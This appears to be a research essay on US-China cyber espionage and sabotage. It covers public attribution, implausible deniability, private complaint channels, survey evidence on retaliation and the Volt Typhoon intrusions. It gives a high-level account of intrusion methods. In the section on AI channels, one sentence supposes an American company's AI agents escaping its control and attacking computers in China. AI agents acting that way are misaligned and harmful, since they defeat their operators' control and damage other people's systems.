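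Accusations from lower down in the government continued through the spring of 2026, despite the reported instruction to avoid unnecessary confrontations. Besides the April advisory, the administration sanctioned Chinese firms that it accused of giving Iran satellite images of American positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI models by training on their output. A few days before the summit, federal prosecutors charged a California mayor with acting as an illegal agent of China. The public record doesn't show whether the White House was unable to stop all of these actions or didn't think them worth stopping. Collard cites research that found American accusations inconsistent in their timing, wording and choice of agency, which is roughly what one would expect if nobody at the top decides most of them.

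### A report that left out China

In February 2026 the American security company Palo Alto Networks published a report called "The Shadow Campaigns". It described hackers who had broken into government bodies and critical infrastructure in 37 countries and scouted targets in nearly every country. Palo Alto attributed this to a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia".

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had tied the group to Beijing and that the researchers were confident of the link. They said executives ordered the change. A month earlier, Chinese authorities had banned the software of about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto. The executives reportedly feared retaliation against the company's staff in China or its clients elsewhere. Palo Alto has five offices in China, and more than 70 people there list it as their employer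 on LinkedIn.

Palo Alto first told Reuters that "attribution is irrelevant". A spokesperson, Nicole Hockin, then called any link between the wording and the Chinese ban "speculative and false", and said the company had chosen its language to inform and protect governments. Nobody disputes that the published report leaves China unnamed, or that Palo Alto had named China in another case as recently as September 2025. The claimed motive for the change rests on two anonymous accounts, which the company rejects but the timing makes plausible.

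If these accounts are accurate, private companies are less eager to publish than the second premise assumes. Thomas Rid told Reuters that naming a state has always carried risks, and that a large company also has to consider whether it is endangering its local employees. Beijing can raise that risk without threatening anyone over a particular report, because a general ban on foreign software can have the same effect.

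Still, Palo Alto's caution hid very little. Its report said that the hackers worked in a time zone that includes China, and that they took an interest in Czech government systems after the Czech president had met the Dalai Lama. Other researchers, including Tom Hegel of SentinelOne, had seen similar activity and attributed it to China. Within about a week, Reuters reported that Palo Alto had left out China's name. To keep such a campaign quiet, Beijing would have to deter every company that could spot it, and those companies' employees, from talking.

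The known cases may make silence seem harder to maintain than it is. Outsiders know about the shelved sanctions and the softened report because somebody talked. If other governments or companies decided to say nothing and nobody talked, there is no public record of it. The known cases are therefore probably a biased sample, made up mostly of those in which secrecy failed.

### What Beijing can hold back

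Chinese leaders seem to have more control over their side of the dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the foreign ministry responded to Trump's July 2026 speech about the 2020 election by denying interference and accusing Washington of meddling in other countries, but did not demand a retraction or threaten punishment. Chinese social media commentators who are usually stridently nationalist were mostly quiet. Experts on China told the newspaper that Beijing saw the speech as meant for American voters and wanted to keep the truce.

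That was a response to an accusation, which is easier to moderate than a response to the discovery of an attack. But it suggests that hawkish opinion in China doesn't force the government to act whenever the United States offends it, and censorship may well help the government resist that pressure. Chinese security companies that coordinate their reports with the state are also unlikely to publish a discovery that the leadership wants to keep secret. The second premise therefore fits the United States much better than China. If American agents damaged a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could probably keep its own agencies and companies quiet for as long as it liked, though it could not stop an American official from talking.

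## The views that room remains or could be made

If someone nearly always talks publicly about an attack, tolerated sabotage can survive only where that talk doesn't force a government to act. Some scholars of covert action think it often doesn't, because a government can keep denying an attack that nearly everyone blames on it, and the denial makes it easier for both sides to leave the matter there. A group of American and Chinese researchers proposes instead that the two governments complain to each other privately before making public accusations.

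### Denials that nobody believes

Since 1948, American directives have defined covert action as activity the government can plausibly deny. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that many successful operations never met that standard. They distinguish whether outsiders can see who is behind an operation from whether the sponsor has acknowledged it, two questions that the American definition combines. When outsiders can see the sponsor but the sponsor admits nothing, the result is implausible deniability.

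British officials drew a similar distinction in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it, and "deniable" if ministers could still deny it in Parliament despite fairly good evidence. Britain was then running a deniable campaign against Egyptian forces in Yemen, and President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about it to send the organisers a Christmas card.

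Cormac and Aldrich see several advantages in a denial that nobody believes. The attacker can show that it is serious without openly challenging the target. In 2007, for example, Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria without admitting it. The strike could warn Iran only if Iran concluded that Israel was responsible. Doubt about who is responsible can also slow an alliance such as NATO, whose members have to agree before they respond. And an attacker that seems to be behind everything may look more powerful than it is.

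Austin Carson's theory of tacit collusion adds a reason why denial can still limit escalation after the press has exposed an operation. As John Schuessler summarises it in the H-Diplo | ISSF roundtable, a government that refuses to acknowledge the obvious shows how committed it is to keeping a war limited. Carson accepts that wide press coverage weakens this effect but doesn't think it eliminates it. Coverage can also help a leader at home. When newspapers reported that the United States was arming Afghan rebels in the 1980s, American hawks could see that President Reagan was doing something about the Soviet invasion.

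The theory is less clear about why the pretence works. Dan Reiter, another contributor, asks why a "fig leaf" should matter when everyone knows what it covers. He thinks the answer probably lies in more general human behaviour, such as the way people at a dinner agree to ignore an embarrassing remark.

Hints can also fail. In the 1960s, British special forces raided Indonesian positions partly to send a warning, but Cormac and Aldrich report that communication inside the Indonesian army was too poor for the raids to work as intended. They also warn that attackers lose some control once rumours multiply. After the invasion of Iraq, many Iraqis believed that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment. If Washington and Beijing both expected deniable sabotage, each might start blaming the other for ordinary breakdowns.

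### Who accuses and who admits

Cormac and Aldrich apply the terms "visibility" and "acknowledgement" to the attacker. An open secret also depends on what the victim's government says in public. The two governments' choices combine to give four outcomes.

| | Author denies or says nothing | Author admits |
|---|---|---|
| Victim stays silent | An open secret, as over Korea. Leaders can easily decline to retaliate. | Leaders can decline if they play down the damage or disown the people hurt. |
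| Victim accuses | The usual situation between Washington and Beijing. Leaders can decline, but critics will notice. | An open challenge. Leaders can decline only by visibly backing down. |

Cases in the top right cell are rare, but something close to one happened in Syria in February 2018. American forces struck a column of fighters that was attacking their local allies, killing dozens of Russians. Washington admitted the strike without saying that it had killed Russians, and Moscow treated the dead as private citizens who were no concern of the Russian army. Cormac and Aldrich think this refusal to acknowledge what had happened helped defuse a possible crisis.

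The difference between the two bottom cells is clearest in the U-2 affair of 1960. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and announced it. The US government at first said the plane had been studying the weather, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that President Eisenhower might not have known about the flight. That gave both men a way out. Eisenhower then took responsibility, Khrushchev demanded an apology, and their summit in Paris collapsed. Since Khrushchev had already made the accusation, the admission seems to have caused much of the further damage.

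A hacking case between the United States and China normally falls in the bottom left cell, and leaders in such cases sometimes decline to retaliate. The Trump administration reportedly shelved sanctions on the MSS even though American agencies had blamed China for Salt Typhoon. Shelving them would have been much harder to defend if Beijing had boasted about breaking into the telephone companies. Denial also lets the accused government give way without seeming to. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, writes in Levite and colleagues' 2022 volume that accused states have sometimes denied an operation and then quietly stopped it.

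The main objection is that in the classic cases the victim kept quiet too. Truman could avoid responding to the Soviet pilots because his own government never publicly confirmed that they were there. Once the FBI has put a hacker's face on a poster, members of Congress can ask what the president will do about it without needing a leak. By the definition used so far, the bottom left cell isn't an open secret, because one of the two governments has officially acknowledged the act.

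In the Salt Typhoon case, the trade truce probably explains American restraint better than China's denial does. Russia denied interfering in the 2016 American election and poisoning Sergei Skripal in 2018, but the United States and Britain still expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions. After a public accusation, a leader's freedom to hold back seems to depend mostly on what else the leader wants from the rival.

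### A competition that both sides accept

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, offer a reason why public accusations might matter less than they seem to. In articles published in 2018 and 2019, they argue that states which share the same networks are in constant contact, and that each keeps looking for gains too small to justify an armed response. Governments learn by trial, rather than negotiation, what the other side will tolerate, and the upper limit is harm equal to that of an armed attack. They call this "agreed competition".

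Suppose Chinese hackers copy the design of a jet engine, and American hackers respond by disabling the servers used in the theft. Both governments might protest loudly, but on this theory neither has broken the tacit agreement, because it limits the harm they do but not their public statements. The agreement would therefore leave room for minor sabotage, with or without publicity.

The main evidence for such an agreement is that years of hacking haven't led to a war, but other theories explain this equally well. In Levite and colleagues, Jon Bateman notes that the United States has never suffered a truly catastrophic cyberattack and takes this as a sign that deterrence works to some degree, but rivals may also have had no reason to attempt one.

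Both governments may be avoiding war without having agreed, even tacitly, on how much sabotage either will accept. Volt Typhoon's pre-positioning falls well short of an armed attack, yet American officials call it unacceptable. Lu writes that Beijing sees Washington as trying to restrict Chinese operations while keeping its own freedom to act. Chinese contributors to the same volume cite "persistent engagement", the American military policy that Fischerkeller and Harknett's work supports, as evidence that the United States is becoming more aggressive.

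### Complaining in private first

The other approach is to delay the accusation. Several contributors to the joint 2022 volume from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes suggest how this could work.

Fan Yang, a legal scholar at Xiamen University, wants to require states to formally request consultations before they publicly blame another state for a cyber operation. The talks would be mandatory, confidential and time-limited. Yang's model is the World Trade Organization, where a government with a complaint must first request talks and can normally ask for a panel of judges only if 60 days pass without a settlement. The victim might get what it wants without embarrassing the accused, and the two sides could put off their argument about how much evidence an accuser should give the public. Yang also worries that poorly supported accusations stir up populism and leave leaders with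 fewer choices, which is similar to Carson's concern about hawks.

Lu proposes a "buffer period" before Washington publishes an accusation, so the two governments can talk. He also wants Washington to "guide and limit" accusations by companies and the press. That is a much larger request, because an American administration has little legal power to stop a security company from publishing what it finds.

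In the conclusion, Lu and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment propose a bargain based on these ideas. The victim's government would complain privately, and the accused government would agree in advance to investigate, report back and say what it had done to prevent a repeat. If the accused showed no good will within a set time, the victim could make the accusation public.

Suppose the FBI finds a Chinese contractor inside an American water company's network. Under this arrangement, it would send Beijing the dates and server addresses. Chinese police might reply that a few employees had acted without permission and been fired. The FBI wouldn't have to believe this, since it could watch whether the logins stopped. Perkovich and Lu expect the complaining state to use its own intelligence for such checks. China's heavy use of contractors might help, because Beijing could discipline a company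 without admitting that it had ordered the intrusion.

A less demanding option is to announce that a foreign state was responsible, and that the government has responded or will respond, without naming the state. Ariel Levite, another of the editors, finds that senior Western officials often do this at first, even when they are confident which state was responsible, partly to leave time for quiet diplomacy. But the name may soon reach the news, as happened with the Palo Alto Networks report.

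### Whether Beijing would act on a private complaint

Perkovich and Lu acknowledge the main American doubt, which is that giving up public attribution is unrealistic without credible assurances that China would heed private complaints. American officials are already more inclined to go public when a private complaint gets no constructive answer. A waiting period also gives the hackers time to change servers and delete evidence. If the FBI had warned Beijing about QTFY's domains, the company could have replaced them before the seizure.

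Some evidence suggests that private requests can work, though it comes from Russia. When President Biden met President Putin in Geneva in June 2021, he gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that hackers should leave alone, and the two agreed that experts would follow up on particular cases. Xu Manshu, a Chinese contributor to Levite and colleagues, credits the renewed cooperation with hurting several ransomware gangs. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of one of them, REvil, and said it had acted on American information. The cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. It also concerned criminals, whom Moscow could arrest without exposing its own spies, whereas complaining about the MSS would mean asking Beijing to investigate one of its own ministries.

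Even if Beijing did respond, the channel would be a poor way to make room for sabotage, because its purpose is to stop operations. At most, it could let a victim overlook one attack in return for a promise that there won't be another. That promise has some value against spying, because the spy loses access and the victim loses no more data. But a saboteur may need only one success. If an attack has already wrecked a factory's machines, the attacker can promise not to repeat it and still have most of what it wanted.

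### Ships that stopped ramming each other

Scott Collard, the naval officer, takes his model from the Cold War at sea. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly shadowed each other, made mock attacks and sometimes collided, and people died. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned the most dangerous manoeuvres. Each side had to give notice of hazardous activities, naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents. According to Collard, the private talks reduced the pressure on governments to respond in public.

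Collard wants something similar for hacking, with designated officials who meet each year to discuss complaints and what each side has done about earlier ones. At sea, such talks helped commanders tell whether a captain had been reckless or was following a deliberate policy. For hacking, they might help officials tell whether a contractor had gone further than the MSS intended.

However, Collard recognises that cyberspace has many more kinds of actors and much less settled law. A captain who nearly hits another ship also knows at once that it happened and usually which navy was involved, while the victim of a hack may need months to learn either. Both navies also wanted to avoid collisions, but an attacker who damages a computer system may have meant to.

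The naval agreement comes closer to tolerance than the other proposals. It allowed the two navies to keep shadowing each other, but at a safer distance. Perkovich and Lu suggest a similar approach to hacking, with rules of "responsible cyber tradecraft". They assume that spying will continue and want to limit the harm it does to bystanders, for instance by discouraging tools that spread out of control or leave openings for criminals. But sabotage corresponds to the collisions the naval agreement was meant to prevent, so rules on this model would make spying safer and leave less room for sabotage.

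The United States and China have had their own, looser naval arrangement since 1998, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled meetings under the agreement to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024, but a channel for discussing hacking would be just as easy to suspend, and that would probably happen when the two governments most needed it.

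### The channels that exist in late 2026

The newest channel between the two governments is for artificial intelligence. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a line of communication for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". AI had already come up in trade talks that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November.

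On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said Washington wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

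A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent had described the channel as a way for either country to send a prompt warning about its own models. That would cover a case in which an American company's AI agents had escaped its control and were attacking computers in China. Officials have not said whether the channel would also accept complaints about the other country's actions, such as a Chinese complaint that American spies had damaged a laboratory.

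The two militaries may also get a better line of communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Its account of the summit's results mentions no channel for discussing hacking. An earlier channel, the cybercrime dialogue that grew out of the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama, appears to have lapsed after a 2017 meeting.

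American and Chinese officials can still discuss hacking when they choose to, as they did in Geneva in 2024 and at the Beijing summit in May 2026. But no known procedure obliges either government to complain privately before making a public accusation, or to investigate complaints it receives. An American official who wanted to keep Chinese sabotage quiet would have to arrange talks case by case and rely on everyone present not to tell the press.

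## What public accusations have led to

Washington and Beijing have often made public cyber accusations against each other since 2014. In most cases the accused government denied the charge or said very little, and the accuser soon went back to negotiating with it on other issues. This record gives some reason to doubt that public accusations rule out tolerated sabotage, since that view assumes leaders have to act once they have named a culprit.

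| Accusation | What the accused government did | What the accuser did next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014: US charges five PLA officers | Denied it and suspended a joint working group | Threatened sanctions in 2015, then reached an agreement with Xi |
| December 2018: US charges two APT10 hackers | Denied it | Continued trade talks, which led to a deal in January 2020 |
| July 2021: US and allies blame MSS-linked hackers for the Microsoft Exchange break-ins | Denied it and accused the CIA | Imposed no sanctions over it; Biden and Xi met by video in November |
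| September 2022: CVERC accuses the NSA of hacking the university in Xi'an | Gave no substantive answer | Publicised the case; Xi met Biden in Bali in November |
| May 2023: US and allies accuse Volt Typhoon | Denied it, blamed criminals, then hinted at a role in private | Disrupted the group's botnet and complained privately |
| 2024–25: US accuses Salt Typhoon | Denied it | Sanctioned one company but reportedly shelved sanctions on the MSS |
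| April 2025: Harbin police name three alleged NSA agents | Took no public reprisal | Offered a reward; trade talks began in Geneva in May |
| October 2025: MSS accuses the NSA over the time centre | Would neither confirm nor deny it | Agreed a trade truce the same month |
| August 2026: US accuses QTFY | Denied it the next day | Received Xi in Washington in September |

The table can't include secret reprisals. According to Nextgov/FCW, a White House counterterrorism strategy released in May 2026 lists offensive cyber operations among the tools it plans to use against groups it considers threats. If Washington has secretly answered Chinese hacking with such operations, the accusations had more consequences than the public record suggests. But a president who retaliates in secret can choose how strongly to respond without the public watching, a freedom that public accusations supposedly take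 away.

Governments also choose which cases to announce, and they may prefer those in which an indictment will look like a sufficient response. Most of these cases involved espionage. The record is therefore good evidence that leaders can publicly accuse someone of spying and then let the matter drop, but much weaker evidence of what they would do after an accusation of sabotage.

### The working group and the 2015 agreement

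China's response in 2014 was the strongest in the table. The two governments had set up a working group on cyber issues, which first met in July 2013. When the Justice Department charged the five officers in May 2014, China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated and suspended the group. The group never resumed in that form, so Washington lost a channel for private complaints.

The damage did not spread much further. Obama visited Beijing that November, and he and Xi jointly announced climate targets. Beijing took no comparable step after later indictments, though some alleged much larger thefts. It may have got used to the charges, or had no channel left worth suspending.

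The threat of sanctions brought a senior Chinese official to Washington in 2015. Obama and Xi then announced an agreement on 25 September, during Xi's state visit. Under the agreement, neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

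That last condition made the promise narrow. A Chinese hacker who copied the design of a jet engine for a Chinese manufacturer would violate it, but one who copied the design so that the Chinese air force could study the engine's weaknesses would not. The promise also didn't cover pre-positioning, sabotage or spying on governments. The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to hold high-level talks twice a year. They welcomed a report by a group of United Nations experts that advised states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure, but they made no separate promise not to do so.

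### The fall in hacking and its return

FireEye, the American security company that then owned Mandiant, reported in June 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer networks. It counted about 60 break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. This is the best-known evidence that American pressure reduced Chinese break-ins.

FireEye saw the decline begin in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, which makes it harder to credit the agreement. The timing fits the indictment of the PLA officers, but also Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack for companies on the side. FireEye attributed the decline to a mixture of Chinese reforms, public exposure and American government action. It could count only the break-ins it detected, so it could have mistaken more careful hacking for a decline.

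The improvement didn't last. By late 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China had broken the agreement, and the charges against APT10 followed in December. Much of the hacking had moved from the PLA to the MSS and its contractors. A trade war had also begun, so Beijing had less goodwill to protect and less reason to expect restraint to spare it American penalties.

The threat of sanctions before a state visit probably influenced Xi more than the indictment alone. Beijing made no similar concession after the accusations of 2018, 2021 or 2023, when Washington either made no comparable threat or had less to offer in return.

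By 2026, accusations hardly seemed to affect the leaders' diplomacy. After the April advisory on hijacked devices and the QTFY seizure in August, the two presidents still met a few weeks later. Beijing had suspended a channel over a hacking accusation in 2014, but this time the two governments opened one for AI incidents.

### How much retaliation Americans want

One explanation for this restraint is that voters don't demand much of a response. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, in which people read different descriptions of an attack and say how their government should respond.

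In an early experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. The research company NSI (2018) published slides by Schneider that describe what seems to be the same design. In each of nine scenarios, an attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means against an American power plant, causing economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout. Participants said whether they supported air strikes in response. Comparing attacks with the same result isolates the effect of the weapon.

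*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of each attack to estimate how much each one matters. It found that Americans generally favour retaliation in kind, but accept escalation as economic damage and deaths increase. Participants also wanted harsher retaliation against states and terrorist groups than against unaffiliated individuals.

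Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, tested how support for retaliation changed with the type of attack, its effects, how long it took to discover and how certain officials were about the attacker. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack, and it fell most when discovery came late or the attacker's identity was uncertain. Support was also lower for physical attacks that were equally hard to detect and trace.

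If Leal and Musgrave are right, a president who accused China of a destructive attack would face much more pressure than one who accused it of spying. If Hedgecock and Sukin are right, the president's certainty would matter more than the damage. The findings may differ partly because a conjoint survey shows people the size of the damage alongside the other features, which may encourage them to weigh it.

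The two researchers also asked 2,500 Americans about the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies used a software update to get into American agencies and companies. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42 percent preferred sanctions, 42 percent wanted to strike back by cyber or physical means, 9 percent preferred a public denunciation and 6 percent preferred no response. When the question described a physical, in-person attack that led to the theft of personal data, more than two thirds wanted to strike back. The public was therefore about evenly divided over SolarWinds when it knew Russia stood accused, which leaves a president a good deal of choice.

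Americans might be less lenient toward China than toward an ally when the evidence about a cyberattack is uncertain. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between scenarios that differed in the suspected attacker and in how sure investigators were. People were less likely to support economic, diplomatic or military retaliation when investigators were less sure, but they gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Shandler said that voters still won't "write a blank check" for retaliation after every attack.

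### Whether a denial lowers the pressure

In their idea of implausible deniability, Cormac and Aldrich assume that a denial can be useful even when few people believe it. Bloch and McManus tested this on three samples of Americans in *Denying the Obvious* (2024). All participants read that a foreign navy had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, then half read that the accused government admitted it and half that it denied any involvement. Participants rated four responses, from public condemnation to war, and the researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

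| Accused country and evidence | Participants | Change in support for escalation after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Iran; observers said the ships looked Iranian | 954 | −13.7 points |
| Qatar; observers said the ships looked Qatari | 477 | −20.4 points |
| Iran; witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | 492 | −3.0 points, barely distinguishable from zero |

A denial clearly helped the attacker when the evidence was thin. In the first experiment, it reduced support for an air strike by 22 percent and for war by 19 percent. Doubt about who was responsible explained about a third of the overall effect, worry about America's reputation 22 percent, and feeling less insulted 10 percent. This partly answers Dan Reiter's question about why a "fig leaf" should matter. A denial leaves some people unsure who was responsible, and others seem to feel less need to respond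 when the attacker hasn't openly challenged them.

Strong evidence removed most of the benefit of denying. The averages in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* imply that support for escalation after an Iranian denial was about 48 points with thin evidence and 64 with strong evidence. The surveys took place ten months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an accuser can increase the pressure on itself to escalate by publishing a detailed case, as American agencies often do and Chinese agencies usually don't. Yet the QTFY advisory was unusually detailed, and Trump received Xi a month later. Either the pressure did not build because most of the break-ins had failed or happened long ago, or Trump felt free to ignore it.

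Bloch and McManus mention an experiment by Pischedda and Cheon about a hypothetical explosion at a NATO base, with Russia as the culprit, in which a denial made no significant difference. Bloch and McManus also expect a denial to have less effect when the attacker is stronger, because fewer people would want to escalate in any case. This caveat applies more to China than to Iran or Qatar.

### How future officers respond

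Most of these experiments concern ordinary citizens, who don't choose the response. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia with twelve casualties, four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was described as either a cyberattack or an armed attack, and the attacker as the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor.

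After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of cadets chose a response that the researchers classed as escalation, meaning a move from cyber to armed force or from insurgents to the state behind them. After an armed attack, 5.0 percent did. The study's design accounts for some of the gap, since someone who has already suffered an armed attack has fewer ways to escalate. To check for this, the researchers compared the cadets' choices with random ones. When Iranian-backed insurgents used a cyberattack, 54 percent of cadets escalated, while random choices would have produced 43 percent.

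The cadets' choice of target for retaliation may be more relevant to China. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27 percent wanted an armed attack on Iran. When insurgents with known Iranian backing carried it out, only 7 percent wanted one, although 71 percent of that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. If Americans think about Chinese contractors in the same way, Beijing's habit of hiring private companies could protect it from the harshest responses even after the FBI has shown who paid them. However, a hacking company in Nanjing is not much like an insurgent group, and the researchers deliberately chose an attacker without nuclear weapons.

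A president under public pressure to act may be able to satisfy it with a small response. Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, asked people to judge a president who had threatened force and then used either cyber or conventional means. Even minor cyberattacks with little practical effect satisfied the demand for action. This would make it easier to avoid a war after an accusation, but harder to keep the affair secret, because voters have to hear about a reprisal to be satisfied by it.

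American behaviour outside the laboratory has been cautious too. *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty* (Kaminska, 2021) examines why the United States tolerates cyberattacks and links its restraint to uncertainty. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports the optimists' argument that no state had answered a cyberattack with armed force, even after Russia cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter and released the destructive NotPetya program. It also reports the pessimists' reply that attacks have been getting steadily worse, so the lack of an armed response so far may be a poor guide to how states will respond to the next attack.

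### Whether Chinese leaders can back down

Research on Chinese opinion concerns military crises more than hacking. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China, one about a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. Participants disapproved when their government made an explicit threat and then did nothing, but they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed, and of the argument that China should wait until it was stronger. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about a confrontation with Japan over disputed islands, and found that leaders could lose less public support for backing down if they used certain justifications, such as an appeal to China's peaceful character.

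These results fit how Beijing responds to hacking. Its spokespeople call the United States a "hacking empire" but rarely say what China will do about it, so they usually have no threat to carry out. The results also fit the muted response to Trump's speech about the 2020 election. It is less certain that nationalist anger at home would push Beijing into a confrontation. Alkon and Logan (2025) point out in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* that many people believe domestic discontent leads to aggressive foreign policy, although nobody had properly tested how this would happen in China.

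The experiments in both countries leave out much of what would happen after a real attack, such as senators demanding a response on television, or Chinese state broadcasters promoting an official view for a week or withholding the news. Participants read a few sentences and answer within minutes. Few of the scenarios resemble sabotage between the United States and China. Surveys also can't compare reactions to an attack that a government announces with reactions to one that it hides, because participants have to learn about an attack before they can give an opinion.

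### Whether naming hackers deters them

The evidence is mixed on whether public accusations stop hacking by military units and agencies. After Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 in February 2013, the unit went quiet for about three months and then resumed its attacks. The longer decline in hacking from 2014 is more encouraging, but hacking had returned by 2018, which suggests that Beijing had mostly moved the work elsewhere. Integrity Technology Group, a company, has appeared in three American accusations since September 2024, which suggests that one accusation is not enough.

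Scott Collard writes in Levite and colleagues that government experts at the United Nations have reported a rise in serious cyber incidents, and he takes this as a sign that public accusations don't curb them. He also thinks that the irregular timing and wording of American accusations weaken any stabilising effect, since the accusations can look politically motivated to the accused. The rise is only weak evidence that accusations don't deter attacks, because hacking has become cheaper and there are more computers to attack, so incidents might have risen even faster without the accusations.

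Publicizing charges can make it harder to punish the individuals accused. Xu Zewei flew to Milan while the American charges were still sealed, and prosecutors made them public only after Xu was arrested. If the FBI had published a wanted poster first, Xu would probably have stayed in China, like the 34 people in the six public cases up to March 2025.

Jon Bateman treats deterrence as an open question. It is hard to settle because no one can count the break-ins that Chinese officers decided not to attempt, as the disagreement over 2015 shows. Supporters can cite the concession Beijing made soon after Washington combined charges with a threat of sanctions, while skeptics can reply that the concession was narrow and that American officials soon said China had broken it.

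## Whether tolerance of spying extends to sabotage

Most of the accusations that had so few consequences were about spying, which both governments do and expect from each other. Each also accuses the other of preparing sabotage, and it is less clear that they tolerate that too.

### Clapper on the stolen personnel files

In June 2015, James Clapper saluted the Chinese for stealing files from the Office of Personnel Management. He also predicted that such thefts would continue until the United States had created "both the substance and psychology of deterrence", according to *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue* (Garamone, 2015).

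That September Clapper told a House committee why he didn't consider the theft an attack. According to the District Sentinel, he said it had involved "no destruction of data or manipulation of data" and was passive collection of a kind the United States does too. Chris Stewart, a Republican congressman from Utah, accused him of playing the matter down. SC Magazine reports that Stewart objected that officials couldn't know how the thieves were using the files, and that Clapper conceded the theft could endanger intelligence officers abroad. Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* (2015) adds that the CIA had to hurry employees out of China, so American tolerance did not depend on the spying being harmless.

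Clapper's test was whether the intruder had destroyed or changed anything. It works well for stolen personnel files, but it doesn't cover what an intruder could do next, so an intruder who sits quietly in a water company's network would pass. What intruders could do next has changed a lot since 2015. In *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report from September 2026, Ferren, Segal and Doshi describe a decade in which China gained dormant access to American water, energy, telephone and transport systems. They think China wants leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause havoc in a war.

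Official attitudes have also hardened. Matthew Ferren, who helped write the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, notes in a separate article that senior Trump administration officials have repeatedly emphasised retaliating against state hackers, though he thinks the administration's strategy misunderstands the Chinese threat. American prosecutors now charge people for some of the government spying that Clapper shrugged off, but President Trump still talks about it much as Clapper did.

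### The American case on Volt Typhoon

The fullest official account of Volt Typhoon is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024. CISA, the NSA and the FBI confirmed that the group had broken into the networks of several infrastructure organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The victims were on the American mainland and in territories including Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies had "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt physical operations, and feared it would do so in a crisis or war.

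The hackers usually got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall, and then stole administrators' passwords, which let them log in much as an employee would. They studied the habits of the technical staff and deleted some records of their access.

A careful spy would do all of this too, so the agencies relied on other signs to rule out ordinary espionage. The hackers did very little with the working passwords they obtained, but they kept coming back for new ones. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. Another sign was that they collected, from one file server, diagrams and manuals for control systems, relays and switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects parts of a power grid.

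The hackers also moved towards the machines that run physical processes. At one water organisation, they spent nine months working their way to a server next to the control equipment, then looked through its saved connections, which potentially gave them access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In another case, they got into one control system and were in a position to reach a second.

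Together these signs make a strong case, but the agencies still had to infer the purpose. They published no Chinese order to prepare an attack, and a military analyst might want diagrams of a power grid only to learn how a base gets its electricity. Bamber and Shelley (2026) recount in *Major Cyber Incident* that when Microsoft first described Volt Typhoon in May 2023, it had only medium confidence that the hackers were developing a capability to disrupt communications. Their entry for a European database of cyber incidents lists the group under data theft and hijacking. The reported Chinese remarks in Geneva, which Schneier quotes from the Wall Street Journal, support the American interpretation because they linked the intrusions to Taiwan.

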